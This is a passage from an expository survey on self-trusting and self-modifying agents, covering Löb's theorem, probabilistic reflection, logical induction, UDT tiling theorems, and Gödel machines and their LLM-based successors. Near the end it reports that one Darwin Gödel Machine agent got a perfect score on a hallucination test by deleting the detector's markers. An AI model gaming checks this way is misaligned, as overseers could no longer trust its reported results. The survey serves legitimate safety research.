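The widely used proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Agda are based on dependent type theory, in which a type can mention a value, as in "list of length 4". Their kernels must decide whether two types are equal, for example whether "list of length 2 + 2" is the same type as "list of length 4". According to *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2025), nobody has yet matched Candle for such a system after 30 years of attempts, and the MetaRocq project had passed 200,000 lines. Proving that the kernel always finishes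 relies on a property that implies the theory's consistency, so no such system can certify itself completely.

Lennon-Bertrand therefore separates what a checker needs to be right when it answers "yes", to be right when it answers "no", and to answer at all. Its "yes" answers are right if type constructors are injective. This means, for instance, that if "functions from A to B" and "functions from C to D" are the same type, then A equals C and B equals D. Injectivity doesn't imply that the theory is consistent, so a theory weaker than the one under study can sometimes prove injectivity. Lennon-Bertrand used this approach to certify two checkers in Rocq for a small version of the type theory. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, took a more practical route and wrote a complete checker for Lean in Lean itself. It can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20% to 50%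 slower than the original C++ checker. Carneiro had taken only the first steps towards proving it correct.

Proving that a checker accepts only what the rules allow establishes line 1 of the parent's argument (whatever the successor does has a proof) but not line 3 (what the theory proves is true). Many useful updates only make a checker faster, though, and those could go wrong at line 1. The theorem prover Milawa already accepts such updates. A user can replace its entire proof checker by supplying a proof that the old checker's rules could already prove everything the new one accepts. As with Wei's rule in the chocolate problem, later versions therefore can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a more permissive system that would require only a proof that the new checker accepts nothing false, but this would need their reflection principle and its large cardinals.

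The lack of a proof that a checker always finishes matters less to a parent than to a mathematician waiting for an answer. If the successor's checker runs forever, the successor never acts, and the parent's criterion already allows for that as the null outcome.

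## Replacing proof by probability

The argument with the camera assumed that whatever a sensor records is true. A real camera sometimes misreads an 8 as a 3, so an agent that relies on one can reach only probable conclusions. Replacing proof with probability weakens Löb's theorem, which helps the parent, but also removes a property of proof that the parent's argument needed.

### How a correct calculation can mislead

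New facts can change a probability but cannot invalidate a proof. The bet from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. With a fair coin, it is worth $30 on average (the draft has $25), above the agent's threshold of $20.

Suppose refusing a bet leaves the agent with $20, and its proposer can see how each coin has landed. Over 100 tosses, an agent that accepted every bet would collect about $3,000, and one that refused every bet would keep $2,000. If a hostile proposer suggests the bet only when the coin has landed tails, the agent gets $10 on about 50 tosses and $20 on the other 50. That totals $1,500, less than it would have with no proposer. If a friendly proposer suggested the bet only on heads, the agent would get $3,500. The verifier would have checked the same calculation each time.

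Even a successor that isn't hostile can cause the same trouble for its parent, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. The parent can prove from the code that the successor accepts only bets it calculates to be worth at least $20. But a bet worth $30 given some of the facts may be worth $10 given all of them, so the parent can't infer that the bet is good given what the parent knows.

The verifier could treat the suggestion itself as evidence. If the hostile proposer suggests the bet, the coin has landed tails and the bet is worth $10. But to work this out, the verifier must know when the proposer makes suggestions, and separating the two was meant to make understanding the proposer unnecessary. The verifier could instead demand everything the proposer knows, but it can't check that the list is complete.

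Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered an extension to probabilistic environments and expected utility, which they call very crude in the draft's abstract. They leave open the problem of finding a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying agents that use probabilities.

### A theory that almost knows its own probabilities

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their subject is an assignment P that gives every sentence of a language a probability from 0 to 1. P must be coherent, which means that it obeys the usual laws of probability and gives probability 1 to everything the base theory T proves. The language also has a symbol for P, so some of its sentences are about P's own values. The theorem is that some coherent P satisfies the following principle for every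 sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If an agent with these beliefs gives rain a probability of 0.62, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201. The same holds for any margin above zero, but the principle doesn't make the agent certain that the value is exactly 0.62.

The margin is what avoids the paradoxes. Let G be the sentence "P assigns me less than 30%".

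- Suppose P(G) is less than 0.3. Then P is certain that it is less than 0.3. But that is what G states, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
- Suppose P(G) is more than 0.3. Then P is certain of that, and so certain that G is false. This makes P(G) = 0, another contradiction.
- So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

The principle permits this value because 0.3 lies on the boundary. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 30% to its being below 0.3 and 70% to its being 0.3 or more. The corresponding sentence about truth, "this sentence is false", can only be true or false, and each possibility leads to the other, whereas a probability can take values in between. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that one P can handle all such sentences together.

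If we replace 30% with 100%, the margin leaves the agent certain of a falsehood about itself. Suppose P gave the sentence "P assigns me less than 100%" a probability below 1. The agent would then be certain that P did so, which is what the sentence says, so P would have to give it probability 1, a contradiction. P must therefore give the sentence probability 1, which makes the sentence false. The agent's error about this probability is smaller than any positive fraction.

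The theorem shows only that such a P exists. No program can calculate it, because P gives probability 1 to whatever T proves and 0 to whatever T refutes, and no program can always tell these two kinds of sentence apart. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his announcement of the result, Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved. He wanted a computable version, and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objected that nobody had shown P to be definable in the language, and that without this the reflection principle lacks teeth. For a parent, the objection is practical. It has to connect its successor's beliefs with its successor's code, and a symbol without a definition provides no connection. (This is also the probabilistic system in which the procrastination paradox reappears.)

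### Löb's theorem for degrees of belief

Löb's proof doesn't require □ to mean proof, and Ahrenbach applied it to knowledge. But Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, in *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, that the same obstacle doesn't arise for confident belief. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would imply that an agent confident of □₉₀φ → φ must also be confident of φ, where □₉₀φ means "P(φ) is at least 90%".

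The eleven-line proof breaks at line 5, the step from □L to □□L. If P(L) is exactly 90%, then □₉₀L is true, but the reflection principle makes P certain only that P(L) is above a slightly lower threshold, such as 89.9%. Line 4 needs the exact threshold in L, so lines 4 and 5 no longer combine. Rewriting L with a threshold of 89.9% doesn't help, because line 5 would then provide only 89.8%.

A broken proof leaves open whether the theorem is true, but a commenter on *Probabilistic Löb theorem* pointed out that any assignment like the one from 2013 must violate it. Let φ be "3 × 5 = 12". T refutes φ, so P(φ) = 0, and P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) is below 90%. It therefore assigns probability 1 to the negation of □₉₀φ, and so to □₉₀φ → φ, even though P(φ) = 0. A proof-based parent can't rule out the provability of φ in the same way, because it would have to prove that T has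 no proof of φ, and so that T is consistent.

P gives every instance of □₉₀φ → φ a probability of at least 90%. If P(φ) is below 90%, the argument about 3 × 5 applies. If P(φ) is 90% or more, the implication is at least as probable as φ, because φ implies it.

The parent can now trust any single belief, but it needs to trust many of them together. If a successor relies on 100 independent beliefs, each with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. The soundness schema would have covered them all with no loss of confidence. The agent might also want a stronger form of trust, in which the chance of φ is less than 30% given that the agent assigns φ less than 30%. This fails for the sentence G, because G is true if P assigns it less than 30%.

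Losing Löb's theorem also makes cooperation harder to guarantee, as Abram Demski noted in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*. DUPOC cooperates with its copy because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that the copy will cooperate. Suppose instead that two programs each cooperate if they are at least 90% confident that the other will. Their beliefs are justified whether both are confident and cooperate or both are doubtful and defect, and nothing selects the better outcome. Demski proposed adapting Payor's argument for cooperation, which does not use Löb's theorem, and asked readers to check his mathematics.

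### Trust in one's later beliefs

The 2013 assignment gives probability 1 to every theorem at once, which no machine could do. A machine's axioms may settle a very distant digit of π, but until the machine has calculated that digit, it should give each possible value a probability of about 10%. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a way of forming such beliefs, which they called logical induction.

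Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain logical induction as a relaxed version of the Dutch book test. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss for whoever accepts them. Suppose an agent pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if φ is false. It has spent $1.20 and will get back $1. The usual test forbids all such losses, which is unfair to an agent that hasn't finished its calculations, since the bookmaker may already know the answer. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with a simple strategy and limited computing time can make unlimited profits from the agent while risking a limited amount.

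One of the framework's theorems concerns self-trust. Suppose the machine asks itself today what it would think of φ if it learned that, on a certain later day, it would give φ a probability above 70%. Its answer is roughly 70% or more. Write Eₙ for the machine's expectation on day n. Then:

Eₙ(φ × I) ≳ 0.7 × Eₙ(I)

Here φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. I is 0 if the later probability is 70% or less, rises in a straight line to 1 just above 70%, and stays at 1 for higher probabilities. Without this rise, a sentence like G could refer to the exact cut-off and make the theorem fail. φ may change from day to day, as long as a fast program can write out the sequence. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

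This lets the machine trust its later beliefs without knowing what they will be. But the theorem describes the long run and doesn't give a date by which the shortfall will be small. Demski and colleagues note that the beliefs can be almost anything on the first days.

The theorem also concerns beliefs, but an agent has to choose actions by estimating what would follow from each one. These include actions it is nearly sure not to take, and it never gets to check its estimates for those. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto added conditions under which a logical inductor can follow a form of updateless decision theory. Demski later said that this form isn't very good and that the work didn't produce a tiling theorem.

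### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

A logical inductor learns to rely on a kind of argument after seeing its predictions succeed. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want a program that can assess the argument itself. One of their examples is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we have no reason to think that the primality of x and of x + 2 are related, we can multiply their probabilities, which gives about one pair for every 85 numbers near 10,000. The sum of this estimate over all numbers is infinite, which implies that there are infinitely many twin primes if the estimate is right.

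The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. That estimate has to be dropped once someone notices that either x or x + 1 must be even. Christiano and colleagues use the term "heuristic estimator" for a program that takes a statement and any set of such arguments, and returns its best guess based on all of them.

They think such an estimator might be able to trust itself. Suppose it receives an argument that a good argument for φ exists, but not the good argument itself. A proof-based agent in this position has □φ but can't derive φ from it. The estimator could treat the existence of the argument as a reason to raise its estimate of φ, and revise the estimate later if necessary. Löb's theorem applies to an agent that accepts the implication "if there is a good argument for φ, then φ". The estimator never has to give this implication a high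 probability, so the theorem doesn't seem to apply.

An estimator of this kind could perhaps conclude that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can prove that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, and it can also prove that all these proofs exist. A self-trusting estimator would take that as a reason to believe that every finite set is consistent, and therefore that ZFC is, since any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. This would satisfy Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement about general statements, in a form open to revision. Christiano and colleagues call the discussion speculative and recommend that most readers skip it. They know of no estimator with all the properties they want. The most developed one they describe can estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, even though the average of a square can't be negative.

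Self-trust of this kind wouldn't stop the hostile proposer. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one value over the other, so that the estimate of A + B + C is 0. Suppose that A is +1 and that B and C are both −1, so the true sum is −1. A proposer that supplies a valid proof of A = 1, and nothing else, moves the estimate to +1, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who looks for arguments that mislead even an ideal estimator will usually find them.

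### Deciding by the prior

Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle but didn't provide an agent that tiles. Demski and colleagues try to provide one, starting from decisions instead of beliefs. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, in which case trust means the agent has no motive to rewrite itself.

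Many agents do have such a motive. In counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that updates its beliefs on the coin will refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could.

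Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in the same year, removes the motive to self-modify. A UDT agent chooses its response to each observation by the response's expected utility under its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything. It therefore pays the $10 without first rewriting itself.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for one observation at a time. This can go wrong when two choices have to match. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first choice before making the second, though it knows which turn it is on. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red both times. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy in one step, so it presses green twice.

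### A policy with its self-modifications removed

In the formal setting of *Understanding Trust*, a policy lists one action for every possible observation, which includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent's responses to certain other observations. Each self-modifying action has a double that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot could rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

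You can then turn any policy into its effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. To do this, you replace each self-modifying action with its double and write into the list the responses that the modification would have forced. The setting excludes cases where this doesn't lead to a single result, such as two modifications that keep undoing each other.

A tiling theorem must also assume that the environment is fair. Otherwise, the environment could lower the utility of every agent that did not modify itself. Under the first such assumption, **Policy Fairness**, two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. For example, a robot's expected utility may depend on whether it walks east, but not on which processor it has.

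Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). The one-line proof is that a self-modifying policy and its effective version behave alike, so they are equally good.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because one calculation settles every choice in advance. The agent never has to trust a later decision, so the theorem does not cover the situation that the Vingean principle describes. A powerful agent also could not work this way, because even with only 20 possible observations and 10 actions for each, it would have to compare 10²⁰ policies.

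Theorem 2 concerns UDT 1.0, which does not settle later choices in advance. The theorem adds an assumption called **Policy Coordination**: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of that policy's actions, considered alone, also looks at least as good as the agent's actual action. The agent with the two buttons violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better overall but each green press looks worse than red. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

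To prove this, suppose that the agent did strictly prefer a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the ordinary action in the effective policy looks at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues consider this theorem better than the first but still not very satisfying, because it relies too heavily on Policy Coordination. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, whatever procedure produced them.

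### Reasoning about a choice not yet made

Theorem 3 makes the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose a hospital robot chooses a load in the morning and a route in the evening, with these utilities:

| | Lift | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 10 | 2 |
| Light load | 8 | 6 |

The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
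- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth as much as its double would be if the agent's policy already contained the forced response.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent knows its evening action only as "whatever belongs to the best pair of actions". It must expect to do at least as well as if it knew the best pair itself.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best evening action, considered alone, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
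- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what the rule will select.

Now suppose the robot can pack the light load and, while doing so, rewire itself to take the stairs in the evening. The proof compares this with what it could do without rewiring:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as packing the light load when the policy already says "stairs", which is 6. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
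2. That is no more than the best load combined with the stairs, which is also 6.
3. That is no more than the best pair, the heavy load and the lift, which is worth 10.
4. That is no more than the best load combined with "whatever belongs to the best pair". This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. The last phrase can become "whatever is best in the evening", by Action Coordination.
6. The robot already knows that it will do whatever is best in the evening, so the phrase adds no information. Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best load without it.

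The robot never has to work out that it will take the lift, so this theorem respects the Vingean principle in a way that the first didn't. Demski and colleagues print an earlier version in an appendix. In place of Action Coordination, it used the stronger assumption that learning the morning's action would never change the best evening action. If the light load with the stairs were worth 9, learning that the load was light would make the stairs best, and only the newer proof would still apply.

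Their main criticism concerns Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the robot to know how good its evening action will be, or else overestimate it, even if it doesn't know which action it will take. They compare this to knowing how strong your next move in chess will be before you have found it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miscalculate in the evening and take the stairs. Packing the heavy load is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Packing it while rewiring itself to take the lift is worth 10, so the robot prefers to rewire itself. An agent that doubts its later judgement has a reason to restrict its later choices, and the theorem covers only agents without such doubts.

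The limit on self-modification is also severe. Demski and colleagues think they can relax it, but expect part of it to remain for agents that learn, because an agent that permanently changes itself never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences. The three theorems also state only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself, so an indifferent agent might still do it.

### A prior that has not finished thinking

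The proof of Theorem 3 uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. The 2013 assignment can handle this self-reference, but no machine can compute it. Demski and colleagues would prefer to build on logical induction, but UDT follows the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary.

They illustrate what they want with another version of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice tosses. In the first case, Omega predicts what the agent would do after those particular tosses. UDT then pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%. It pays after nine heads in ten tosses, when the chance is 10/12, but refuses after 20 heads in 20 tosses, when the chance is 21/22. In the second case, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might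 have seen, and UDT pays whatever the tosses were.

So UDT takes the evidence into account if Omega did when making its prediction, and otherwise ignores it. An agent that treated the results of its own calculations the same way could abandon its poor early beliefs whenever it had no reason to keep them.

No existing theory achieves this, partly because it's unclear what such an agent observes when it has only thought for longer. Demski and colleagues use the agent's complete list of probabilities as the observation. But a sentence describing the whole list is longer than any sentence on it, so the agent has no probability for that sentence. In unpublished work, Eisenstat extended logical induction to assign probabilities to these long sentences, so that every change of belief counts as learning one of them. His rules still permit an agent that is certain its list will never change. Whenever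 this agent's beliefs changed, it would learn something it had considered impossible. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would suffice for a more realistic tiling theorem.

### Allowing for mistakes

An unrefereed follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption they criticised most by letting the agent's expectation in line 4 fall short of the value of the best pair by some amount ε. The rest of the proof still holds, so no self-modifying action is better than the best ordinary one by more than ε. For the robot that fears a miscalculation, ε is 0.8, exactly what it would gain by rewiring itself. Errors in lines 5 and 6 add to the total, but no step multiplies them.

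The agent then faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the rewards. It follows a 2023 model by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, in which competing hypotheses pair recommended actions with promised rewards, and the agent tests whether it receives those rewards. If the agent tracks the rewards well enough, its average error over all rounds so far tends to zero. According to the follow-up, the agent can also use this result itself. Every quantity in the bound is one of the agent's own estimates, and it acts on them directly, so it needs no beliefs about its beliefs.

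A low average error is a weak guarantee for something as lasting as a rewrite. Suppose the error is 0.8 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero in all the others. After 10,000 rounds the average is 0.008, but there have been 100 rounds in which the agent might have preferred to rewrite itself, and such rounds will keep occurring.

The main result still assumes that the agent's choices are independent, meaning that its morning action is no evidence about its evening action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* gives an example where they aren't. One morning action is worth 0.9 if a good evening action follows and 0.2 if a bad one does. Another is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so the first is better in both cases. But if the first is always followed by the bad evening action and the second by the good one, the agent will value the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, and choose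 the second.

The follow-up offers two ways to do without independence. The agent can check that its chosen morning action is at least as good as every alternative, whatever it does in the evening. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the agent may miss the best policy overall. Alternatively, it can commit to exploring, which means trying actions that look inferior in order to learn their value. Exploring secures the best policy in the long run, but only if the agent can bear the losses from its experiments. With the two registers, nearly every experiment would cost $1,000.

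## Replacing a program by a better one: proof and testing in Gödel machines

An agent that can't rely on experiments has to judge a change to its own program before trying it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a computer, the Gödel machine, that does this by proof. It may replace any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the replacement is better than carrying on as before.

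### How the machine works

The machine runs for a limited number of time steps, and its utility is normally the total reward it can expect from now until the last step. Its initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. One part acts on the world and can be any existing learning method. The other is the proof searcher, which reasons from axioms about:

- the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory
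- the rewards for certain inputs and the costs of computing and acting
- the environment, which may include only a set of probability distributions that it could follow
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols
- the initial program itself
- the utility function

The program can contain a description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text. The machine then works as follows:

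1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Their instructions only let them add an axiom, apply a rule of logic or record something from the machine's memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof.
2. One of these programs may also write a candidate to replace the machine's current program.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof has the form "at time t, switching to the candidate has higher utility than continuing the search".
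4. If it does, and time t hasn't passed, the machine hands control to the candidate at time t. The candidate may then overwrite everything else.

Sensor readings enter the proofs through the memory. The machine can record, for example, that four particular bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555, and use this as a theorem from then on.

The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest such program would take alone, but the constant can be huge. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 10⁻²⁰ of the time, which is about one step every 3,000 years on a computer that executes a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber hopes that the machine will soon find a proof that lets it speed up its own searcher.

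### The argument for global optimality

A machine that accepts one improvement after another could get stuck with a program that is better than similar programs but far from the best. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine avoids this because it compares switching to each candidate with continuing the search, including everything the search would find later.

Suppose a candidate would overwrite the searcher and earn a total of 50, while the searcher would soon find another candidate that earns 80. Switching now is then worth less than continuing to search, so if its axioms are true, the machine can't prove that switching now is better. It waits and gets the 80. Schmidhuber calls the switch to the second candidate globally optimal, but the comparison covers only what this searcher would find in the time available. If a program worth 200 exists but the searcher would never reach it, the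 machine still gets only 80.

The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. As with the theory W, consistency isn't enough, because a proof that favors a switch guarantees an improvement only if what the machine proves about switches is true.

The comparison also makes switches hard to justify. The machine has to show that continuing its search is worth less than switching to the candidate, so it needs an upper limit on what the rest of the search could achieve. That limit is easy to find in one of Schmidhuber's examples, where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. In most environments, the machine would have to predict the results of a search without carrying it out.

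### Where Löb's theorem applies

Schmidhuber's paper discusses Gödel's incompleteness theorems but doesn't mention Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object in their draft that the Gödel machine presumably runs into the Löbian obstacle, because it uses a single formal system throughout. Their example is a rewrite that replaces the machine's proof checker with a faster one that accepts exactly the same proofs. The machine can prove that the two checkers agree, but this doesn't prove that either approves only good rewrites.

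One of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy proof is that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the effort. Suppose the machine receives a reward of 1 an hour and the faster searcher would find its next rewrite 100 hours sooner. If the rewrite raises the reward to 2 an hour, the machine gains 100 by making it sooner. But if the proof that justified the rewrite was wrong and the reward falls to 0, the machine loses 100. To prove that speed helps, the machine therefore has to prove that the rewrites it will later accept are improvements, which requires the soundness schema for statements about rewrites.

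In answer to a related question, Schmidhuber says that a proof of the first rewrite must already cover all the later rewrites that follow from it, so all levels of self-improvement collapse into one. This correctly describes what the proof has to establish, but doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof. He also argues that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, humans can't do much better than the machine. But here the designers can do better, because they can trust the machine's axioms from outside.

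The obstacle doesn't affect every rewrite. When the machine deletes its searcher and presses the lever forever, it has no later proofs to trust. It may also be able to approve a faster searcher that keeps to the old schedule and gives the time it saves to the part that acts on the world. The old and new programs would then make the same later rewrites at the same times, so the comparison wouldn't depend on whether those rewrites were good. The machine can also replace its axioms, but Schmidhuber's example only adds theorems that already follow from them, which would save time but give the machine no new grounds for trust.

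### Satisficing, maximising and accepting improvements

Even an agent that fully trusted its proofs would need a standard for what to prove. A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10¹⁵, and a plan has a 30% chance of yielding 10¹⁶, a 60% chance of yielding nothing and a 10% chance of yielding −10¹⁶. Its expected utility is:

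0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵

The plan reaches the threshold exactly, so the agent may accept it despite the 10% chance of disaster, even if a little more searching would have found a plan that yields 10¹⁶ for certain.

A maximising agent would choose the better plan, but it has to show that no available alternative beats its choice. That quickly becomes impossible as the number of alternatives grows. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and an agent that evaluated a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to get through them.

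The third standard is to accept any change that improves on the present program. The draft calls this meliorising and counts the Gödel machine as an example. This standard avoids both the arbitrary threshold and the endless comparison, but the result depends on where the agent starts and what it finds first. Suppose a disaster threatens 7 billion people and the present program would save nobody. A new program that saves 1,000 people is an improvement, so the standard accepts it. If the new program then stops searching, everybody else dies, even if another hour of searching would have saved them.

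Schmidhuber's comparison with continued search is meant to prevent this. If the search would find a way to save everybody, switching to the program that saves 1,000 isn't better than continuing. If the search would find nothing in time, the machine should switch, but it may be unable to prove that and could let the 1,000 die as well. Schmidhuber also offers a looser version, in which the machine only has to prove that the candidate is at least as good as continuing, but that proof needs an upper limit on the search too.

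### Attempts to build one

In 2011, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a family of possible implementations, based partly on a virtual machine they had built to run self-referential code. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible implementations to the arrival of powerful agents based on large language models, but these agents implement only the self-rewriting half of the design, without the search for proofs.

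Searching for long proofs is slow, and it is also hard to know what the axioms should be. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool should help, but whether it does depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that the tool will help. Schmidhuber's axioms include probability theory, so uncertainty alone isn't the problem.

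Schmidhuber used tests before he turned to proof. In his success-story algorithm of the 1990s, a program modified itself and periodically undid any modifications that hadn't been followed by a higher rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because a proof can establish in advance whether a modification is worth making, while a test might take the rest of the machine's life.

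### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues keep the self-rewriting and replace the proof with a coding test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that tells the model how to work and what tools it has. The agent may change the code but not the model. At first it has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

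1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

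The last step is more permissive than any of the three standards, and this helped. Two ancestors of the best agent on the SWE-bench benchmark, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 rounds, the best agents could edit individual lines instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench consists of real programming problems in Python, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

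| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, after switching to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, after switching to the model o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The differences between the columns are more informative than the scores themselves, which come from old models and are a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. The improvements carried over to other models and to the other benchmark, so the agents hadn't merely adapted to one set of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make all the modifications, progress soon slowed, which suggests that better agents were also better at rewriting themselves. Progress also suffered when they kept only the latest agent,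 because one bad rewrite made the next ones harder.

Scores on small tests can overstate progress. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. One likely reason is that picking the highest scorer from many agents favours agents that were lucky on those tasks.

The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and set strict time limits. The agents couldn't alter the archive or the procedure for choosing parents. The researchers also monitored the changes, using the archive to trace them from parent to offspring. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the generated agents.

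In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same loop to reduce hallucinated tool use, where a model reports the output of a tool it never ran. One agent did cheat on this test, getting a perfect score by removing the markers the detector looked for instead of solving the problem. In the terms of the 2013 draft, the proposer had interfered with the evidence the verifier relied on. A verifier that demanded valid proofs from true axioms would have prevented this.

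### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent which is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. But an agent could score well and still produce poor offspring, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 chooses parents by the performance of all their descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this measure's true value could simulate a Gödel machine. This makes sense because Schmidhuber's comparison also counts all the later rewrites that a change makes possible. But a real system can only estimate the measure from the descendants it has already tested, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its choices are right.

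Other successors change more of the procedure. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a second agent that reviews the coding agent's work before the full test, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes how the two agents evolve together. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. This brings it closer to Schmidhuber's idea that no part of the software should be fixed, but leaves fewer parts outside the system's control for people to rely on.

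Rewriting its own program can make a machine much faster or better at a task, but it doesn't extend what the machine can compute in principle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed program with the same resources could simulate the entire process, including the rewrites.

### A limit on the chance of a bad change

Replacing proofs with tests brings back the risk that accumulates over many rewrites. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, an agent that tests 100 such changes will almost certainly accept at least one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting a single error budget for all of the machine's rewrites.

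They fix a distribution of tasks and define the utility U of a program as its average score on them. A mistake means adopting a candidate whose U is no higher than that of the current program. If the total budget is δ, attempt number k may use:

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

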